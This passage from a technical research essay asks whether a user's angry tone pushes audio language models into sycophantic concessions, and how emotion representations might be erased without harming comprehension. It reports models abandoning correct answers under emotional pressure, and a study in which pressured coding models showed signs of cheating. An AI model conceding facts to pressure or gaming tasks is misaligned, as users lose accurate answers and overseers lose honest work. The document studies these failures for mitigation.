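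A model sometimes concedes to a calm challenge and sometimes keeps its answer after an angry one, which allows another check. If a patch from a calm run in which the model conceded still reduces concessions, the patch isn't just copying a decision to keep the answer.

### What text models suggest about the link

Anthropic researchers tested whether emotion representations affect sycophancy in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026). They built emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its hidden states on stories about characters feeling particular emotions. Steering with vectors for positive emotions, such as happiness and love, made the model more sycophantic, while suppressing them made it harsher. This is good evidence that emotion representations can influence whether a model agrees with a user. It doesn't show that a user's emotion normally changes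 those representations enough to alter an answer, as mediation requires.

The same study found separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion. The model uses both for the user and the assistant, depending on whose turn it is. If audio models do something similar, a user's anger would be represented as the current speaker's emotion during "are you sure?" and as the other party's emotion once the model begins to reply. A direction found at the audio positions might then have little effect at the answer position, even if the model still represented the user's anger there.

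There could also be two mediators in sequence. The model might encode the user's anger, then shift towards an apologetic or fearful tone for its own reply, and then concede because of that tone. Removing the encoded anger would block the whole sequence. To test whether the reply's tone causes the concession, a researcher could leave the encoded anger in place but reset the emotion of the reply to its value in the calm run. Pearl calls the effect along a chosen route a path-specific effect.

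It isn't clear that anger should increase concessions. In the Anthropic study, it was positive emotions that raised sycophancy. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* similarly found that joyful and encouraging prompts drew more agreeable replies than angry or insecure ones. By contrast, Li and colleagues found in experiments with Reddit posts that telling models a user was angry made them withhold more criticism, but the design measures only a total effect. The angry challenge in the worked example could just as well have produced a rate of 6 per cent instead of 18, and the same formulas would apply.

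A large internal response to emotional pressure doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behaviour. *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) gave a small Qwen model impossible programming tasks, then sent follow-up messages in eight tones. Messages about urgency moved the final-layer hidden state furthest from its position after a calm message (a distance of 41), but only 3 of 20 replies showed signs of cheating. Messages labelled "pressure" moved it less (24), yet 11 of 20 replies showed signs of cheating. But the pressure message also said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, so permission to cheat probably explains more of the result than tone does. A spoken experiment avoids this problem by using the same words in every tone.

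Usman also steered the models along the direction from calm to pressure, but on only four prompts. This raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8 to 58.7 per cent in the model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered it from 15.8 to 11.8 per cent in the model with 0.8 billion. With so few prompts, either change could be due to how they happened to be worded.

Finally, the mediator might be something broader than anger. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested six text models on scenes that convey emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. Linear probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. They were slightly worse at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, especially in the smallest models.

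Keeman then copied hidden states from texts with explicit emotion words into runs on these scenes. In the three models with detailed results, this patch succeeded in all 17 pairs where the two texts had different emotions and in seven of the eight where they had the same one. Keeman concludes that the patch transfers a general signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then derives the specific emotion from the scene.

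The difference between the groups is weak evidence for this conclusion, because if one of 25 patches fails at random, it will be among the eight same-emotion pairs about a third of the time. The paper's definition of success also conflicts with the conclusion. It defines success as a shift in the model's prediction towards the emotion of the text that supplied the patch. By that definition, a patch from a text about rage succeeds by making the model answer "rage", which would mean that it does transfer a specific emotion. The conclusion makes sense only if success meant identifying the scene's own emotion, as the discussion of the results implies.

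The idea is still worth testing in audio, because a voice model might concede to any emotional speaker. The experiment could replace the angry component with a calm one and, in a separate run, with a sad one of similar strength to the angry one. If concessions stayed at 18 per cent with the sad component but fell to 13 per cent with the calm one, the mediator would more likely be a general representation of emotion than one specific to anger.

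## Editing the emotion representation without harming comprehension

Premise 5 is that researchers can edit a model's encoding of emotion so that an angry voice no longer affects its factual answers, while the model still understands speech. Understanding speech involves several abilities, and an edit can damage some without affecting others. An edited model should keep at least these four.

| Ability | Test |
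| --- | --- |
| Word recognition | Transcribe calm and emotional recordings |
| Question answering | Answer spoken questions, and tell "you're sure?" from "you're sure" |
| Emotion recognition | Name the emotion in new speakers' voices |
| Fitting responses to distress | Choose the right action when the words stay the same and only the voice changes |

Deleting emotion everywhere in the model would necessarily fail the last two tests. If the deletion were perfect, a calm recording and a tearful one with the same words would produce the same hidden states, so the model would have to treat someone sobbing "I'm fine" like someone saying it cheerfully. The edit should therefore keep emotion in the model but stop it from affecting which facts the model asserts.

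Showing that an edit does not harm comprehension takes many test questions. Suppose the edit leaves average accuracy unchanged but flips 4 per cent of answers between right and wrong. A researcher would need about 2,500 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that any loss is smaller than one percentage point. A test with 100 questions would probably show no significant damage even if there were some.

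### Projecting out a direction

The simplest edit takes the direction d (of length 1) that separates angry from calm speech and removes each hidden state's component along it:

h ← h − (h · d) d.

Afterwards, h · d is zero for every recording. This edit removes more than the shift in the mediation experiment, which subtracted only the average difference between angry and calm clips and left the variation among angry clips in place.

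A two-dimensional example shows how projecting out an emotion direction can damage comprehension. Let h = (3, 4) and let the emotion direction be d = (1, 0). Suppose the model decides whether it heard a question by reading h along the direction c = (0.6, 0.8). That reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. Projecting out d turns h into (0, 4), and the reading falls to 3.2. The loss is (h · d)(d · c) = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If d and c were perpendicular, d · c would be zero and the projection would not change the reading, however strong the emotion was.

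The loss also varies between recordings. The state (−1, 7) has a reading of 5.0 too, but projection changes it to 5.6. Two recordings that had the same reading now have readings of 3.2 and 5.6.

How much the emotion direction overlaps with others depends on the layer. In *DUET* (2026), a study of emotion in speech synthesis, the directions for emotion and speaker identity were nearly perpendicular at the layer where a probe detected emotion best, even though the two share cues such as pitch, energy and timing. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* examines Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time, and attributes about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotion directions to the speakers they had in common. These measurements concern speaker identity, but for the Canberra conversation, the overlap with whatever distinguishes a question from a statement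 would matter more.

One remedy is to protect the comprehension direction. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) first removes the part of the directions to be erased that the protected directions can explain, then projects out only the remainder. In the example, removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along c = (0.6, 0.8) leaves the direction (0.8, −0.6). Projecting out this direction never changes the reading along c, but it may not remove the influence of emotion.

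Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, present an alternative called SPLICE, which uses an oblique projection to move a state parallel to the erased direction until it reaches the protected direction. The table compares the methods' readings along c in an example where an angry voice adds (1, 0) to the calm state (3, 4), giving (4, 4).

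| Edit | Calm voice | Angry voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Project out (1, 0) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Protect c, then project out the remainder | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Oblique projection | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Only the oblique projection removes the effect of anger and keeps the original calm reading. It can do both because the example has just one property to protect. SPLICE preserves the correlation between hidden states and the labels that the researcher supplies, such as "question" and "statement", and nobody has a full list of labels for comprehension. Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on gender, professions and stereotypes in text, so its value for speech is unknown.

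Holstege and colleagues also prove that if two projections erase the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on the edited states, with no penalty on large weights, makes identical predictions after either projection. A newly trained probe would therefore find the question–statement distinction equally intact after the plain projection and the oblique one. But the language model isn't retrained, so it would still read 3.2 after one and 5.0 after the other. Researchers can detect this kind of damage only by checking the edited model's own answers.

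### Erasing a concept from every linear classifier

Other directions may still carry the emotion after one projection. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the directions it uses, until no linear classifier can predict the emotion. Each round removes more of the hidden state, which may include information the model needs.

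Belrose and colleagues found a way to do this in one step in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average state. To erase the difference between angry and calm speech, it is therefore enough to make the two averages equal. For two classes, their formula reduces to

h ← h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where δ is the average angry state minus the average calm one, μ is the average of all states and Σ is their covariance matrix. The fraction estimates how much of the angry–calm difference a given state contains, and the edit subtracts that amount. Of all the linear edits that equalise the averages, this one moves the states the least, measured by mean squared distance. It is usually an oblique projection, whereas earlier methods had assumed that a perpendicular one was best.

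A small change to the states in a direction the model relies on can do more harm than a large change elsewhere, so moving the states as little as possible doesn't guarantee the least harm. The result also depends on the recordings used to compute δ. Holstege and colleagues give the example of job applications, where erasing gender can make predictions of an applicant's profession less accurate because the two are correlated. Similarly, people who sound angry in podcasts mostly say angry things, so erasing "anger" learned from podcasts would also remove part of what the words mean.

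Comparing recordings with the same content avoids most of this problem. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) computes emotion directions for speech synthesis from recordings by the same speaker, with the same transcript where possible. It also rescales each edited state to its original length, so the edit changes only the state's direction.

Emotion can remain in the model's representation even when every emotion has the same average. Suppose that along some direction, every calm clip has the value 0, half the angry clips have 2 and the other half have −2. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier fails, but squaring the values separates the two emotions perfectly. A language model's layers are nonlinear, so they could do something similar. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that nonlinear classifiers can still recover information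 after existing erasure methods are applied, and proposes a method that resists them. It also measures how much useful information is lost as erasure becomes more thorough.

Researchers disagree about how to close this gap. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses only perpendicular projections, which help preserve the distances between states, and assumes that a limited set of directions contains all the information about the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues that existing nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether a concept has been removed or only made harder to recover. It uses an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds the states) and proves that erasure succeeds under stated conditions.

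An edit meant to prevent concessions may not need to erase anger so thoroughly. If the model's tendency to concede depends only on the part of the anger representation that a linear probe can read, removing that part is enough, even if a nonlinear probe can still find the rest. An edit that defeated every probe would be of little use if the angry voice still caused as many concessions as before, so researchers would have to measure the concessions.

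### Turning emotion up in models that speak

Most published edits of emotion in speech models strengthen or redirect it, and few try to remove its influence on answers. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) does include an erasing edit, which subtracts an adjustable share of the component along an emotion direction:

x ← x − β(x · s)s.

Here, s is the emotion direction and β sets the strength. But the system is a speech synthesiser that reads out a given text, so it gives no factual answers that the edit could harm.

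*Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* comes closer, because it tests what happens to a model's words when its emotion neurons change. Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and MiniCPM-o 4.5 heard a neutral sentence and had to repeat it in an angry, happy, sad or surprised voice. The researchers selected neurons only from attempts in which a recogniser heard the right emotion and the word error rate was at most 15 per cent. This rate is

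WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the original,

so it can exceed 100 per cent if the model adds enough words. The researchers then multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by 1 + α. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are below, with the gain in correctly conveyed emotion according to two automatic judges.

| Strength α | Gain in target emotion (points) | Word error rate (%) | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
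| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | | 19.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 19.3 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 20.7 | 4.00 |
| 1.0 | 4.3 / 3.6 | 29.7 | 3.99 |
| 2.0 | 8.9 / 20.7 | 203.7 | 3.91 |

At the strongest setting, the model made two errors for every word it was supposed to repeat, yet its speech sounded almost as natural as before, so a test of sound quality alone would have missed nearly all the damage. The researchers calculated the error rate from the text the model wrote, not from a transcription of its speech, so the errors reflect its word choice, not slurred pronunciation.

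Some of the damage occurs whichever neurons are changed. At α = 1, amplifying random neurons raised the error rate by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the selected ones. When neurons were selected using people's judgements of which attempts had succeeded, instead of a recogniser's, amplifying them raised the error rate by 5.6 points and kept most of the gain in emotion. Kimi-Audio's error rate rose less, from 2.8 to 4.7 per cent.

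In a listening test with 20 people, the edited version of Qwen2.5-Omni conveyed the target emotion better in 62 per cent of comparisons and worse in 27 per cent. Similar edits to the module that synthesises its speech had almost no effect. The emotion of the voice therefore seems to depend largely on the same network that chooses the words, which may be why it is hard to change the emotion without also changing the words.

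Switching the neurons off is closer to what premise 5 requires, and it made Qwen2.5-Omni worse at producing the matching emotion. In recognition tasks, switching off emotion-sensitive neurons also lowered accuracy on the matching emotion by 12 to 15 points. Such an edit would therefore fail the third test in the checklist, even if it stopped the concessions.

Steering degraded Moshi's speech too. According to *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the emotional effect was strongest when the added vector was about 30 per cent as long as a typical hidden state, before being scaled down further in deeper layers. Beyond that, intelligibility fell faster than emotion improved. Even at the chosen strength, the word error rate on fixed sentences rose from 24.3 per cent to 32.2 for anger, 51.4 for sadness, 61.8 for happiness and 71.5 for surprise. Random vectors of the same length gave rates of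 21 to 29 per cent, so the vector's length wasn't the main problem. The rate without steering was already high, partly because the study used a compressed version of Moshi.

The directions for anger, happiness and surprise were very similar in Moshi, which helps explain why steering towards anger often produced happy speech. The study tried to fix this by projecting out the direction the emotions shared. Removing half of the shared component raised the anger score from 0.18 to 0.29, halved the happiness score and lowered the word error rate to 22.6 per cent. Removing all of it reduced the anger score to 0.02, and removing any amount worsened the results for surprise.

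What these emotions share, which is probably mostly arousal, is thus also part of what makes an angry voice sound angry. An edit meant to remove arousal but keep anger, or the reverse, might need a different strength for each emotion. The study scored emotion with a single classifier and no human listeners, so the exact strengths may not be reliable.

The word error rates in both studies measure the models' output rather than their comprehension, which is what the checklist concerns. A model that rambles when its emotion neurons are twice as active may still have recognized every word. Turning emotion down may also be safer than turning it up. Moving an angry recording's state to the calm average produces a state close to that of ordinary calm speech, which the model routinely processes, but doubling the activity of its emotion neurons may produce a state that no recording would. The damage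 at high strengths is a good reason to test an erasing edit carefully, but it doesn't show that such an edit would do similar harm.

### Training selected layers

Developers can also change a model's weights. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio to consider a speaker's age, gender and emotion. Linear probes could read these attributes well in the first seven of each language model's 28 layers and increasingly poorly after that. The next eight layers were best for reading what the speaker wanted. The researchers therefore trained only the first 15 layers, so that the model would combine the two kinds of information.

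Their 9,000 synthetic recordings came in pairs that had the same neutral words but different voices. GPT-4.1, a text model from OpenAI, wrote a suitable reply to each. In some runs, a temporary classifier at the fifteenth layer was also trained to predict the speaker's attribute, which encouraged the layers below to preserve it. GPT-4.1 then graded the trained models' replies, giving 1 if a reply suited the speaker's emotion, 0 if it was generic and −1 if it suited a different emotion. The table gives the average grade, along with helpfulness on VoiceBench, a general test of voice assistants.

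| Layers trained | Emotion score, Qwen2.5-Omni / Kimi-Audio | Helpfulness, Qwen2.5-Omni / Kimi-Audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.02 / 0.02 | 73.4 / 76.9 |
| All 28 | 0.39 / 0.62 | 71.2 / 75.8 |
| First 15 | 0.46 / 0.62 | 71.8 / 75.2 |
| First 15, with the classifier | 0.50 / 0.63 | 72.3 / 76.1 |

Emotion began to affect the replies, while helpfulness fell by about one point. Training only the last 13 layers left the emotion score at 0.02 in both models, so the choice of layers mattered. Yang and colleagues also tested the models on 70 questions in children's voices about tasks that are risky for a child, such as repairing a lamp. The share of suitable replies rose from 7 to 97 per cent in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4 to 99 per cent in Kimi-Audio, although these questions weren't in the training data.

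The same model wrote the training replies and graded the results, which may have inflated the scores. Results were also worse with voices from other synthesisers. For gender, Kimi-Audio's share of suitable replies fell from 96.5 per cent to between 68.5 and 75 per cent.

Peng and colleagues used a similar method to improve how models use acoustic information, and checked more carefully for damage to comprehension. They trained layers 2 to 11 of Qwen2.5-Omni and 10 to 25 of Gemma-4 12B, the ranges where probes became less able to read several cues. The training data contained about 104,000 questions about how recordings sounded. To protect comprehension, they added a "content anchor" of 16,000 questions, most of them about what speakers had said. The training minimised

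L = L_CE + 16 · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ),

where L_CE is the usual training loss on the acoustic questions. The second term applies to the anchor questions and measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities p_θ have moved from those of the original model, p_base.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Gemma-4 12B | Qwen2.5-Omni |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about the voice or recording as a whole | +18.9 | +12.8 |
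| Questions about stress, pitch and similar patterns | +30.8 | +44.4 |
| Questions about the words | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Questions about the words, trained without the anchor | −10.5 | −5.6 |

The last row is the clearest measure of how attention to sound can harm comprehension, and the anchor prevented that harm on average. But Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni both improved more on stress and pitch without the anchor. The benefits for emotion were less reliable. On seven conversational tasks about emotion and sarcasm that didn't resemble the training questions, accuracy fell by 4.1 points in Gemma-4 12B and rose by 4.3 points in Qwen2.5-Omni.

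Neither training method was meant to stop concessions, and either could make them more common by helping the model detect anger that it used to miss. The content anchor keeps answers close to the original model's, so if the original model already gives in to angry voices, the anchor would tend to preserve that fault. Yang et al. and Peng et al. could test this by challenging their trained models' correct answers in calm and angry voices.

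### Should a model ignore tone?

One way to protect factual answers is to make the model ignore tone altogether. This is easy to check, because the model should answer a sentence identically whatever tone it is spoken in. A cascade that passes only the transcript to its language model comes close to ignoring tone without any editing. Ignoring tone also removes the need to decide when an emotion is relevant, and it prevents the model from acting on an emotion it has misjudged.

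But some decisions should depend on the voice. VoxParity, the benchmark behind Mangla's tests of voice agents, draws on rules and common practice in 14 sectors. In one scenario, a caller tells a debt collector that they can pay forty dollars, which is all they have until Friday. The agent is normally expected to take the payment, but if the caller is sobbing, it is expected to start a hardship review. In another, someone places a bet by phone, and the agent has to check their age if the voice is a child's.

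Across 28 systems, the agents carried out the routine request in 41 per cent of the calls where the sound warranted a protective response, and overreacted in 12 per cent of the ordinary calls. A cascade working only from transcripts did worse on both counts, at 58 and 15 per cent. In a fairer comparison, the same system received either the recording or its exact transcript. Using the recording reduced unsafe routine actions in these scenarios by 12 percentage points and didn't change the rate of overreaction.

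VoxParity also has a stricter score, which counts a scenario as handled only if the system acts correctly on both versions of the call. This score would reveal an edit that deletes emotion. An exact transcript is the same for both versions, so a system that ignores the sound can never handle a scenario in which the correct actions differ. The best system, Gemini 3.7 Flash, handled 35 per cent of 130 such scenarios. Even this score is low, which makes damage from an edit harder to measure because the model has little ability to lose. It might make sense to first train a model to respond to distress, then test whether an edit preserves that skill.

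The alternative is a model that hears the tone but holds its answer. In terms of the log-odds formula, the final hidden state could still differ between an angry and a calm challenge by some vector d, as long as

(u_Canberra − u_Sydney) · d = 0.

The model could then use the speaker's anger to choose a gentler phrasing without the anger directly affecting its preference between the two cities. This condition covers one pair of answers at one position, and a model would need a similar condition for every fact it might discuss. A fixed projection is unlikely to satisfy them all, so training seems more promising.

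Whether the second approach works depends on how cleanly tone's influence on facts can be separated from its influence on everything else. Ibrahim and colleagues' text models became less accurate when trained to be warm, which suggests that the two influences can be linked. Peng and colleagues' anchor suggests that they can be separated, since the models learned to use the sound of a recording without losing accuracy on its words. But Peng and colleagues didn't test emotional pressure, so it isn't known whether the separation would hold when a user is angry.

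Some questions are also hard to classify as factual or not. In one recording from Yang and colleagues' study, the speaker asks how many sleeping pills a person should normally take. The usual adult dose doesn't depend on who is asking, but a model shouldn't give a child the same reply as an adult, and it should probably respond differently to someone who sounds desperate. Whatever the model asserts should be true in every case, but it may withhold a fact, add a warning or ask whether the speaker is safe.

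Stating such rules in the prompt takes fewer resources than retraining. When Mangla added a rule of the form "normally do X; if the caller sounds Y, do Z" to scenarios that had none, correct actions rose by 17 percentage points in both models tested. A developer could instruct a voice assistant to let the speaker's tone affect its manner and its concern for safety, but never the facts it gives. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the assistant give in less often to angry speakers. Developers could also have an audio model handle the conversation and a separate text model answer factual questions from the transcript alone. The audio model might still abandon the text model's answer when the user shouts.

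Training could target the problem by asking the model the same factual question in a calm and an angry voice and penalising any difference between its answers. This would compare the model's answers across voices, whereas the content anchor compares the model with an earlier version of itself. The penalty would have to apply only to the fact asserted, because penalising every difference in wording would teach the model to stop acknowledging the user's frustration. Training would also need correct answers as targets, because a model that gave in equally often to both voices would incur no penalty.
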